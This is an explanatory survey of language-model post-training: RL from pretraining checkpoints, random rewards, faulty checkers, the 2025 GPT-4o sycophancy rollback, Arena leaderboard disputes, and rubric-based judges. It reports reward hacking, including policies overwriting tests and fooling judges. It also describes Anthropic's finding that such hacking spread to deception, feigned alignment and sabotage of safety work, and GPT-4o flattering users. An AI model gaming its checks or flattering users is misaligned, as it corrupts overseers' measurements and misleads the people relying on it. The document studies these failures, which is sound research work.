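In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) argue that SFT narrows a model more than reinforcement learning does. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied GRPO to checkpoints along the way. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, GRPO raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%, although some runs at this stage failed to improve. GRPO improved both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to pretrained checkpoints, but when applied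 after SFT it improved pass@1 and lowered pass@32.

This doesn't fully answer Yue and colleagues, whose mathematics experiments also started from base models without SFT. Their base models often overtook the trained ones only after tens or hundreds of attempts, so a test that stops at 32 could miss the effect. A small, weak model also has more room to improve. But the result does show that reinforcement learning doesn't always cause narrowing. Bansal and colleagues also found that on harder problems, adding mathematical text to pretraining increased the gain from GRPO more than quadrupling the model's size did.

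The distinction between reliability and ability matters less in long tasks. A model that gets each step of a 20-step task right 95% of the time completes the whole task 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task 82% of the time. Making each step more reliable can therefore allow a model to complete a task that the base model would almost never finish. None of these experiments establishes a limit on what the leading labs' much larger training runs can achieve.

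### Learning from random rewards

Other experiments in 2025 raised the possibility that some gains do not depend on the reward being correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes the best-known result. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on the newer AIME 2025.

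*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes such results to contamination, meaning that the model had seen the test problems during pretraining. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a new test that no model could have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* also found that the official chat format sharply lowered the untrained Qwen model's scores, so some of the apparent learning may only be adjustment to the format.

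A competing explanation is that PPO-style clipping favors whatever a model already does. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, clipping limits how far an unlikely token's probability can rise in one update, but a token that starts at a probability of 0.90 has a cap of 1.08, so clipping never limits its rise. Random updates might therefore strengthen the model's existing habits, and Qwen's habit of reasoning in code happens to work well for mathematics.

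*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disagrees with both accounts. It finds the effect of clipping too small to act as a useful signal, and it reports gains in other model families, which it links to the strength of the starting model. It rejects contamination as an explanation because its training data is not among Qwen's listed sources. But Qwen may still have seen the test problems, which is the more serious concern.

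*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds evidence that the prompt matters too. It trained OLMo-2 with random rewards on prompts made of random tokens, and the results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The instruction can elicit useful behavior that the model already has, and some random updates then strengthen that behavior.

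In Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model. A Qwen model's gain on an old benchmark is weak evidence for a new training method unless the study also includes a random-reward baseline and tests other model families.

### When the checker is wrong

A checkable reward is still a proxy for what the developer wants. A checker can reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. If it accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of correct ones, the average gap in reward between correct and wrong answers is

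$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

A checker that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones has a $J$ of 0.7. If the errors are random, the policy still learns, but more slowly. When $J$ is zero the policy learns nothing, and when $J$ is negative training makes it worse.

Programs that compare mathematical answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones, such as "0.5" when the reference is "1/2". In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. Four configurations of common checkers accepted 53.8% to 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. Sometimes the reference itself is wrong, as with 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a widely used coding benchmark.

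Software tests more often accept wrong answers, because no set of tests covers every case. For about 28% of sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software bugs, an automated attacker could find a known-incorrect fix that passed the tests. DeepSeek tried to reduce this problem by having a model write candidate tests and keeping only those that accepted known correct programs and caught known errors.

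Formal proofs have a related weakness. A proof checker such as Lean confirms that a proof of the formal statement is valid, but not that the statement matches the intended problem.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the number of errors matters less than whether the policy can learn to cause them. When the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% using clean rewards. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. In another study, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the checker accepted the word only half the time, the policy did not learn to exploit it.

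Policies also find such loopholes in ordinary checkers. One group trained models to infer logical rules from examples but checked only whether the models labeled the examples correctly. The models learned to list the labels without finding a rule, and one did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks. Another policy learned to answer in Chinese because its checker wrongly rejected English answers.

These results qualify Lambert's explanation that most RLVR setups don't need a reward model because models are robust to over-optimization on such tasks. The explanation holds when the checker's mistakes are rare or hard to trigger, and developers have to establish this for each task.

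### Reward hacking that spreads

The most serious failures occur when the policy can change the checker, for example by overwriting the tests. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini ended up cheating in 99.9% of attempts and actually solved only 1.2% of the problems. Cheating can also pass between models through training data. Researchers fine-tuned six models on another model's solutions, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed.

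Developers can close many loopholes by fixing the grader. In one set of agent tasks, better-protected graders cut successful exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing genuine success. For mathematics, having a small language model review only the answers that the program rejects raised the trained policy's accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and training time by about 6%. But a language model can also be fooled. One policy trained against a model-based checker wrote little more than "Thought Process:" in 94% of its answers by the end, because the checker accepted it. Judges that score answers against rubrics, or lists of criteria, have the same weakness.

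Anthropic reported in November 2025 that learning to cheat on coding tests can also make a model misbehave in other situations. Its researchers told a model about ways to cheat, then trained it in real coding environments where those methods worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also became more deceptive in unrelated situations, pretended to share its developers' goals, and sabotaged AI safety work, although the training had not rewarded any of this. Because the researchers had supplied the methods, the experiment does not show how often a model would develop this behavior without that help.

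Anthropic then tried ordinary RLHF as a remedy. The model behaved well in conversations like those in the RLHF data but still misbehaved in some agentic tasks. It worked better to tell the model in the training prompts that exploiting the tests was acceptable in that setting. The model still exploited them, but the misbehavior largely did not spread to other situations.

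## User approval as a training signal: GPT-4o and the leaderboard dispute of 2025

Most conversations with an assistant have no answer that a program can check, so developers still need people's judgments. A company with a popular product can collect these for free from its users. In April 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, OpenAI added a reward for answers that users approved of. It withdrew the resulting model within days. The same month, researchers and developers were arguing over Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by visitors' votes. Companies had strong reasons to tune their models to rank well on it.

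### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

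OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29 and blamed too much weight on short-term feedback. On May 2 it published a fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describing how it trains and tests its updates. OpenAI uses several rewards at once in reinforcement learning, based on whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave.

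OpenAI often tests many small changes separately and then combines them in one model. The April update combined changes to the handling of user feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. It also included a new reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

A simple way to combine rewards is a weighted sum. Suppose the main reward scores a candid answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.5, while the thumbs reward scores them at 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs reward has a weight of $w$ and the main reward has the rest, the candid answer's lead is

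$$0.3(1-w) - 0.5w = 0.3 - 0.8w.$$

Once $w$ exceeds 0.375, training favors the flattering answer, even though the candid answer still scores higher on the main reward. OpenAI has not published its actual weights or scores.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. A/B tests, which compare the reactions of a small share of users given the new model with those of other users, suggested that people liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process had no test for it. The company gave more weight to the offline and A/B results than to the expert testers' impressions and released the model.

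The A/B tests were a weaker check than they appeared because one of their measures was users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the new reward had trained the model to improve. A good result on that measure showed that training had worked as intended but was poor evidence that the model had become more useful.

OpenAI promised to let behavior problems such as deception or a bad personality block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

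### What OpenAI established and what it suspected

OpenAI's account establishes what the update contained, what the tests showed and how the company decided to release it, but is more tentative about the cause. OpenAI wrote that it "believed" the changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a general effect. The clearest test would have been to train a version without the thumbs reward, but the company did not report doing so.

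Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, inferred that OpenAI had probably trained a reward model to predict whether users would give an answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Such a model learns from single answers instead of pairs. The standard loss would be $-\log \sigma(r)$ for an answer with a thumbs-up and $-\log(1-\sigma(r))$ for one with a thumbs-down, where $r$ is the reward model's score for the answer.

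Both answers in a preference pair have the same prompt and rater, so a generous rater or a pleasant topic does not favor either one. Thumbs ratings lack this control. A reward model could learn to associate cheerful language with approval just because people asking for a birthday poem may be in a better mood than people disputing a bill. Users who click the buttons may also differ from those who don't, and Lambert had long wondered who regularly clicks thumbs-up.

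He suspected that the thumbs reward was too easy to over-optimize, and wrote that reinforcement learning with several rewards always optimizes the simplest one. This isn't always true, because the result also depends on how the rewards are weighted. But a policy can make almost any answer warmer, while making answers more accurate may require abilities it lacks. The thumbs reward could therefore have caused much of the change even with a modest weight.

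### Sincere votes and later judgments

Users who vote carefully and honestly can still favor praise over a useful warning. Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a plan to quit a job and open a café. One answer praises the plan, and another warns that the rent would take most of the revenue. The user may sincerely find the praise more helpful, because it will only become clear whether the warning is right months later, after the vote has entered the training data.

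Votes on single answers also don't measure effects that build up over many answers. One compliment on a draft is probably harmless. If the assistant compliments every draft, its praise no longer helps the writer tell a good draft from a bad one, though each compliment may still earn a thumbs-up. John Schulman's concern about having the same person write a prompt and judge the answers applies to ChatGPT's buttons, since users rate answers to their own prompts.

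Averages can also hide serious harm. If 98 users in 100 slightly prefer a more encouraging assistant but it pushes the other two toward a reckless decision, the encouraging version wins the vote by a wide margin. OpenAI said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that it had not made this use a primary focus.

OpenAI first responded with a plan to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help in cases like the café, where users eventually learn which advice was better, but it would help less if users keep enjoying the flattery. The software engineer Sean Goedecke argued that people objected to this version of GPT-4o because its flattery was too obvious, and that companies would still have an incentive to build a model that flattered more subtly. He compared the result to the feeds of TikTok and Instagram, which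 are very good at holding people's attention.

### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Chatbot Arena, renamed Arena in January 2026, collects approval in a more controlled way. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count toward the rankings.

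Arena fits the Bradley-Terry model to these votes, with one strength for each language model instead of a score for each answer. It reports the strengths on a scale like that of chess ratings, where model A beats model B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}.$$

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. A model does not need to face every other model, because the calculation accounts for the strength of its opponents.

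By 2024, people were asking why the small GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group that started the leaderboard, answered with a method called style control. It adds terms for style to the prediction:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big).$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the two models' strengths, and each $z_k$ measures the difference between their answers in length, headers, lists or bold text. Each difference is relative to the two answers' combined total, so 20 extra tokens matter far more when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens than when they have 500 and 520. The coefficients $\gamma_k$ show how strongly each feature is associated with winning. Fitting the strengths and coefficients together stops a model from getting credit for wins that its style alone would predict.

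Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249. Between otherwise equal models, an answer one standard deviation longer than usual relative to its rival would win about 56% of the time. Lists had a coefficient of 0.111 when LMSYS controlled only for formatting, but 0.031 when it also controlled for length, so much of their apparent appeal came from appearing in longer answers. The rankings moved considerably, though the top model stayed in place:

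| Model | Overall rank, before and after style control | Rank on hard prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

Style control can also remove credit that a model deserves. Working through a problem step by step makes an answer longer and more likely to be correct, and the regression can't fully separate the effect of length from the effect of correctness. LMSYS acknowledged this and said it hoped to run randomized trials.

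Arena added tone and emojis to the controls in April 2025. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues used a Gemini model to classify the tone of each answer and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. The number of emojis had almost no effect once they accounted for tone. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues had already found that human raters, GPT-4 and leading reward models all favored emojis, so part of that preference may be for the enthusiasm that comes with them. These controls don't detect sycophancy itself, since an answer can endorse a user's mistake in a calm tone and without any formatting.

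### Llama 4 Maverick

An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell on the leaderboard when Chen and colleagues controlled for tone. It had risen to second place in early April 2025, which confused users, who did not find it better than some models ranked below it, according to the news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. Meta had submitted a version "optimized for conversationality" rather than the one it released to the public.

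Arena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customized the model for human preference, according to a statement quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's matchups, added the public version to the site and changed its rules. The votes for the experimental version may have been sincere, but the ranking was misleading because readers took it as evidence about the public version.

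### The Leaderboard Illusion

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena's rules gave large companies a broader advantage. They analyzed about 2 million matchups and 243 models. Many of the team worked at Cohere, an AI company with models on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than its competitors' models.

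Arena let companies test several versions of an unreleased model under code names and then publish a score only for the one they released. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Even if all the versions are equally good, the one with the highest score has probably been lucky, so its score is too high on average. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the size of this effect in its simulation, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

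Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and that choosing the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes would inflate the score by only about 11 points. A rough calculation supports a figure of that size. After 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest-rated of 50 equally good models would be rated about 2.25 standard errors too high, or 14 points. Another 3,000 votes after release would halve that overestimate to 7 points when combined with the first 3,000.

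Singh and colleagues also submitted the same 8-billion-parameter model twice. It scored 1,069 under one name and 1,052 under the other, and four other models scored in between. Arena correctly pointed out that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the two scores were statistically consistent. But this does not answer the objection, because a company that can choose between two noisy scores will choose the higher one.

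Fresh votes remove only the part of the gain that comes from luck. Companies can also use private tests to find the version that Arena's voters actually like best. In a second experiment, two different versions of a 32-billion-parameter model scored 1,097 and 1,059. Their intervals overlapped too, but at least some of the gap could be a real difference in appeal. Arena considers it a benefit that its tests help companies find their best model. The company, then called LMArena, wrote that optimizing for millions of people's preferences was "a positive thing". Willison objected that hiding the other scores encourages companies to game the leaderboard and deprives the public of useful information about how well they build models.

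The two sides also disagreed about data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's models had received 20.4% of the data and Google's 19.2%, while all models with downloadable weights together had received about 39%. Arena's own figure for open models was 40.9%, so there is little dispute about the totals. Arena said it showed the best models more often to improve visitors' experience. It weights votes to keep this from biasing the scores, but the companies behind those models still receive more prompts to learn from.

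To see what this data was worth, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures with different shares of Arena data:

| Share of Arena data | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on Arena Hard | Score on MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled a model's win rate on Arena Hard without improving its general knowledge. Arena objected that a language model scores Arena Hard, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters. The objection is fair, but Arena Hard's prompts do come from Arena users. Singh and colleagues also found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, so training on one month's data can help a model win votes the next month.

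Arena kept private testing but tightened its rules. Since September 2025, it has labeled a privately tested model's score "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after release. Arena's policy of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets companies test several versions and receive the results privately. If Arena publishes a score before a model's general release, the company must confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model. This requirement addresses the Maverick problem, but companies can still choose among unpublished scores.

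### Preference tuning as a craft

Lambert instead concluded from these failures that preference tuning is a product craft that requires taste and intuition, and that developers can't abandon it just because it is messy. He expects gains from verifiable rewards to level off eventually, but thinks RLHF will never be fully solved. People want different things from an assistant, and no checker can determine how warm, blunt or talkative it should be.

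Lambert also thought the best models tend to be the ones closest to going too far. The withdrawn version of GPT-4o might have been better for most tasks and failed only at personal reflection and debate. This is speculation, but it points to a difficulty for a company that offers one default personality to hundreds of millions of people. Lambert praised OpenAI for having a Model Spec that explicitly discouraged sycophancy, because it let outsiders see that the behavior was a mistake and not a goal.

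Many people Lambert respected believed OpenAI had made the model sycophantic on purpose. He disagreed, partly because the people he knew who trained model behavior at leading labs were not trying to increase engagement. His account is useful evidence of intentions, but a reward based on approval can produce flattery even if no one wants it. His view of OpenAI may have become harsher since then. The introduction to ChinaTalk's *The AI Attention War*, an interview with him a few months later, lists as one topic why OpenAI was "trending toward engagement farming and sycophancy".

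The case for keeping preference training is strong because some of the qualities people want in an assistant are matters of preference, but this does not mean a user's immediate reaction should be the reward.

### Feedback and sycophancy tests in 2026

In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, which Willison quoted in May 2026, Anthropic reported sycophantic behavior in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, and described these two subjects as exceptions. An average across all conversations would have made the problem look much smaller. Users may also care deeply about the answers in these subjects, and nobody can easily check them.

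In March 2026, Arena published results from a test of whether models challenge questions based on nonsensical premises. Across more than 80 models, the rate of clear objections ranged from 2% to 91%. The test covers only part of sycophancy, and a model may also accept a false premise through ignorance. Still, the range shows that current training methods do not inevitably produce models that go along with the user.

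Developers still receive feedback from Arena's users. Under its 2026 policy, Arena shares conversations from private tests with the companies to help them improve their models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports two new biases in the votes that appeared when Arena began turning some ordinary chats into matchups partway through. Voters favored the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier replies. In May 2026, Arena added a term to its Bradley-Terry calculation to correct for each bias.

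In June 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard for agents that uses people's votes and also their behavior, such as whether they download a file, express disapproval or ask the model to try again. Behavioral signals need careful design too. Arena's original steerability score measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model had more chances to score well if it made more mistakes, and earned no credit for getting everything right the first time. In September, Arena changed the score to count every turn it could judge.

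## Rubrics and reasoning judges for work without a checkable answer, 2025 and 2026

Developers increasingly use a language model to judge work such as essays, medical advice and research reports. No program can verify that such work is good, and a user's thumbs-up may only mean that the answer was pleasant to read. Some judges compare answers and write out their reasoning before scoring them. Others check each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria that is often specific to a single prompt.

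### How Nvidia trained a judge that reasons

A generative reward model writes an assessment before it gives a score, so it can work through a claim or compare two answers point by point. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes how Nvidia built one by training a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model with GRPO.

Each training example contained a conversation, two candidate answers and three ratings. Two of the ratings gave each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. The third ranked the pair from 1, meaning the first answer was far better, to 6, meaning the second was. The judge reasoned about the answers, then predicted all three numbers. Its reward was

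$$R = -10F - |h_1 - h_1^*| - |h_2 - h_2^*| - |q - q^*|,$$

where $h_1$, $h_2$ and $q$ are the predicted helpfulness scores and ranking, the starred values are the ratings in the data, and $F$ is 1 if the output has the wrong format and 0 otherwise. Suppose the data rates the answers 4 and 2 with a ranking of 2, and the judge predicts 3, 2 and 3. It is off by one on the first score and by one on the ranking, so its reward is −2. A perfect prediction earns 0.

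This gives judging a reference answer, but that answer is still largely human opinion. Nvidia took its examples from synthetic safety data, HelpSteer3 and a subset of Arena's votes. Human preferences therefore still shape what the judge rewards, even though nobody rates the policy's answers during training.

Nvidia then used the judge to train Nemotron 3 Nano, which has 31.6 billion parameters. The policy generated 16 answers to each prompt. Comparing every pair would have taken 120 judgments, so Nvidia arranged the answers in a circle and compared each one only with the next, which took 16 judgments. Each answer appeared in two comparisons, in a different position each time to reduce the effect of order. Its reward was the average of its two helpfulness scores. When the judge gave both answers in a comparison the same score, the ranking broke the tie. For example, two answers that each scored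 4, with a ranking of 3, would become 4.5 and 3.5.

The policy's responses grew longer during this training, mostly in the reasoning before the answer, which the judge did not receive. Nvidia does not consider this reward hacking, since the model was using more computation to write better answers. But because chat prompts rarely need long reasoning, Nvidia added a term that favored the shorter responses in each group, and a bonus for the shortest response if its quality score was in the group's top fifth. Verbosity fell by 30% during training without loss of accuracy.

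*Nemotron 3 Nano* cites earlier work in which generative reward models handled unfamiliar answers better than Bradley-Terry models did. It also reports that its own judge became more accurate on reward model benchmarks during training, though benchmark accuracy does not reliably predict how well a policy will train.

### Judges that write their own criteria

DeepSeek's generalist reward model, from April 2025, writes criteria for each prompt and then evaluates the answers against them. A developer can use more computation to sample several evaluations and combine their scores, which can improve the judgment. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) consider this approach too inefficient for large-scale training because the judge must write criteria every time.

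A judge's written reasons also need to be sound. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, who found flawed criticisms behind 20–30% of strong judges' correct verdicts, looked for a way to correct this in training. Asking another language model whether a criticism was sound worked poorly. On 49 examples the team had labeled, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time and GPT-5 mini 49%. When the models instead measured how well the criticism's main points matched the human rater's explanation, accuracy rose to 92% and 86%.

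The team then trained judges with a reward of 0 for a wrong verdict, 1 for a correct one, and a bonus if the judge's reasons also matched the human's. These judges did better than judges trained on verdicts alone. Because few datasets include explanations, the team trained another model to predict the bonus for examples without them, and kept updating it as the judge changed. The method still relies on human feedback, but it uses people's reasons as well as their choices.

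### From a list of criteria to a reward

A rubric usually fixes the criteria before training begins. For each criterion $k$, the judge decides whether the answer meets it, giving $s_k = 1$ for yes and 0 for no. With a weight $w_k$ for each criterion, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

Suppose a user describes some symptoms. The rubric gives a weight of 5 to naming the correct diagnosis, 3 to saying that the condition is an emergency, and 2 to mentioning the usual treatment. An answer that gives the diagnosis and treatment scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7, even though it doesn't say that the condition is an emergency. An answer that gives the diagnosis and the emergency warning but leaves out the treatment scores 0.8.

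The sum also treats the criteria as independent. In their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that some criteria only make sense if others are met. The right dose of the wrong drug is worthless, for example, but a plain sum would still give credit for the dose.

Rubric rewards have several forerunners. Anthropic's constitution applied one short list of principles to every prompt. OpenAI's rule-based rewards, from 2024, were closer to a modern rubric. For safety training, OpenAI broke its policy on refusals into simple statements about a reply, for example that it apologizes or that it judges the user. A language model checked which statements were true of each reply, and OpenAI added the resulting score to the score from its ordinary reward model.

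In July 2025, Scale AI's *Rubrics as Rewards* trained models on medicine and science with a separate rubric for each prompt. It tried both a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion and a single overall score from a judge given the whole rubric. The overall score can reflect how the criteria interact, but it is harder to see why an answer received it.

Kimi K2, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released the same month, criticized its own answers and weighed the criteria against its own standards for a good answer. This removes the need for a separate judge, but the model may miss the same faults in judging an answer that it missed in writing it.

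### Telling excellent answers from good ones

Zhang and colleagues argue that a reward's accuracy matters most among the best answers, because training shifts most of the probability to answers near the top of the scale. The optimal policy in RLHF multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an answer that scores 0.9 gets a factor about 55 times as large as one that scores 0.5.

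The team calculated the effect of a reward that ranks some answers in reverse order. When the reward reversed the best answers, the policy's win rate collapsed as the policy moved further from its starting point. A reward that ranked only the top 10% of answers correctly came close to the ideal result at moderate distances.

Rubrics were least reliable for comparing strong answers. The team had GPT-4.1 write a rubric from each prompt alone, then checked how often the rubric scores agreed with GPT-4.1's own choice between two answers. The two agreed on 66.2% of pairs from a weak model but only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. The test counted ties as errors, so the lower figure does not mean the rubrics were worse than guessing. Many of the strong answers probably tied because they met the same criteria, and GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers with tied scores.

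To separate such answers, the team showed GPT-4.1 two of the best available responses and asked it to turn the difference between them into a new or more precise criterion. In one medical example, two answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a requirement to mention urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. After repeated rounds with strong answers from various models, agreement on the difficult pairs rose to 47.9%.

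Policies trained on the refined rubrics performed better, and over-optimization began later. Compared with the initial rubrics, the refined ones raised the policies' win rate against Qwen3-8B from 21.7% to 34.4% in health and from 37.2% to 49.6% in finance. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged these wins, so another measure is useful. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the score rose from 0.300 to 0.351.

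### Who chooses the criteria

Drawing finer distinctions this way brings rubrics close to preference data, because the new criteria come from comparing two answers. The weights also reflect preferences. Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to weight each criterion from 1 to 3, with a 3 if "user would be frustrated" by an answer that failed it. Someone still has to make these judgments, but a rubric makes them visible, so people can dispute and correct them.

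Language models write many of the rubrics in large training sets, sometimes poorly. Chen and colleagues describe a study of 1,147 difficult pairs in which human-written rubrics improved the accuracy of leading judges by an average of 27% over model-written ones. The models' rubrics gave too much weight to length and format and too little to unstated requirements, such as whether a task was feasible. Giving the models more computation did not close the gap. In another study, GPT-4o was already a weak judge on JudgeBench, with 55.6% accuracy, and adding carelessly generated rubrics lowered its accuracy to 42.9%.

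This gives developers a reason to pay experts. The raters behind InstructGPT and Llama 2 mostly ranked answers, but many raters now write the task and the grading standard. According to Fast Company Middle East, AI training companies hire physicists, mathematicians, photographers and art critics to create sample problems, solutions and rubrics. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta get tens of thousands of part-time experts through the startup Mercor. An account in Briefly's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers* describes hundreds of people on one project writing prompts, then an ideal answer to each, then a detailed checklist of what made that answer ideal.

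Writing a rubric takes more expertise than choosing between two answers, but a rubric may stay useful for longer than a set of comparisons. Meta had to keep buying comparisons because each new version of Llama 2-Chat wrote different answers. A rubric describes what any answer should achieve, so it still applies after the policy changes. It stops being useful once nearly every answer meets its criteria.

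### Training on expert-built tasks

*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (Mehta and Chen, 2026) measured what such data can add to a strong open model. Both authors work at Surge AI, the data company that built the five training sets and four of the study's twelve main benchmarks. They trained Nvidia's 120-billion-parameter model separately on each set, with no supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first. Hidden tests graded the software tasks, while GPT-6.1 Sol judged the rest against rubrics or experts' answers.

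For two of the sets, the reward included a bonus for meeting every criterion:

$$R = \frac{c + 0.5a}{1.5},$$

where $c$ is the share of criteria met and $a$ is 1 if the answer meets them all and 0 otherwise. With ten criteria, an answer that meets nine scores 0.6 and one that meets all ten scores 1. The last criterion is therefore worth 0.4, while each of the others is worth about 0.07. This gives the policy a strong reason to turn a good answer into a complete one.

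The model improved on all twelve benchmarks, by 4.5 to 13.8 points, though on one coding test the margin of error included zero. These are some of the results for the versions trained on rubrics:

| Benchmark | Training data | Score before and after | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench (precise instructions) | Complex constraints | 72.3% → 76.8% | Program |
| MultiChallenge (long conversations) | Complex constraints | 58.3% → 66.6% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
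| AutomationBench (office tasks) | Tool use | 14.8% → 27.5% | Program |
| GDP.pdf (questions about documents) | Documents | 10.4% → 24.2% | GPT-6.1 Sol |

The first three rows are more convincing because their grader was not the judge that supplied the training reward. MultiChallenge also tests multi-turn conversations, although the training set had only single requests. On GDP.pdf, the same judge used the same grading prompt in training and testing, so part of the gain could come from learning what that judge accepts. Surge AI also built that benchmark.

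Expert-written rubrics also contain errors. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude agents audited GDP.pdf's published rubrics and judged 49 criteria broken. After Mehta and Chen removed those and clarified the instructions for 27 others, the measured gain rose from 13.8 to 18.6 points.

The study compares each trained model with the original, so it shows that reinforcement learning on these tasks works, but not how much of the gain depends on having experts write them. Model-written rubrics or ordinary preference data might have produced some of the same improvement.

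### When the judge gives credit too easily

A rubric reward can fail because the judge misapplies the criteria or because the criteria leave something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI measured these problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then graded the same answers against the same rubrics.

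At each checkpoint, the team looked at criteria that the training judge had just begun to count as met and calculated the weighted share that all three reference judges rejected:

| | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the reference judges before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the reference judges before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
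| New credit that the reference judges rejected, medicine | 39% → 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credit that the reference judges rejected, science | 63% → 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score after medical training | Peaked at 0.293, then fell | 0.316 at the end, still rising |

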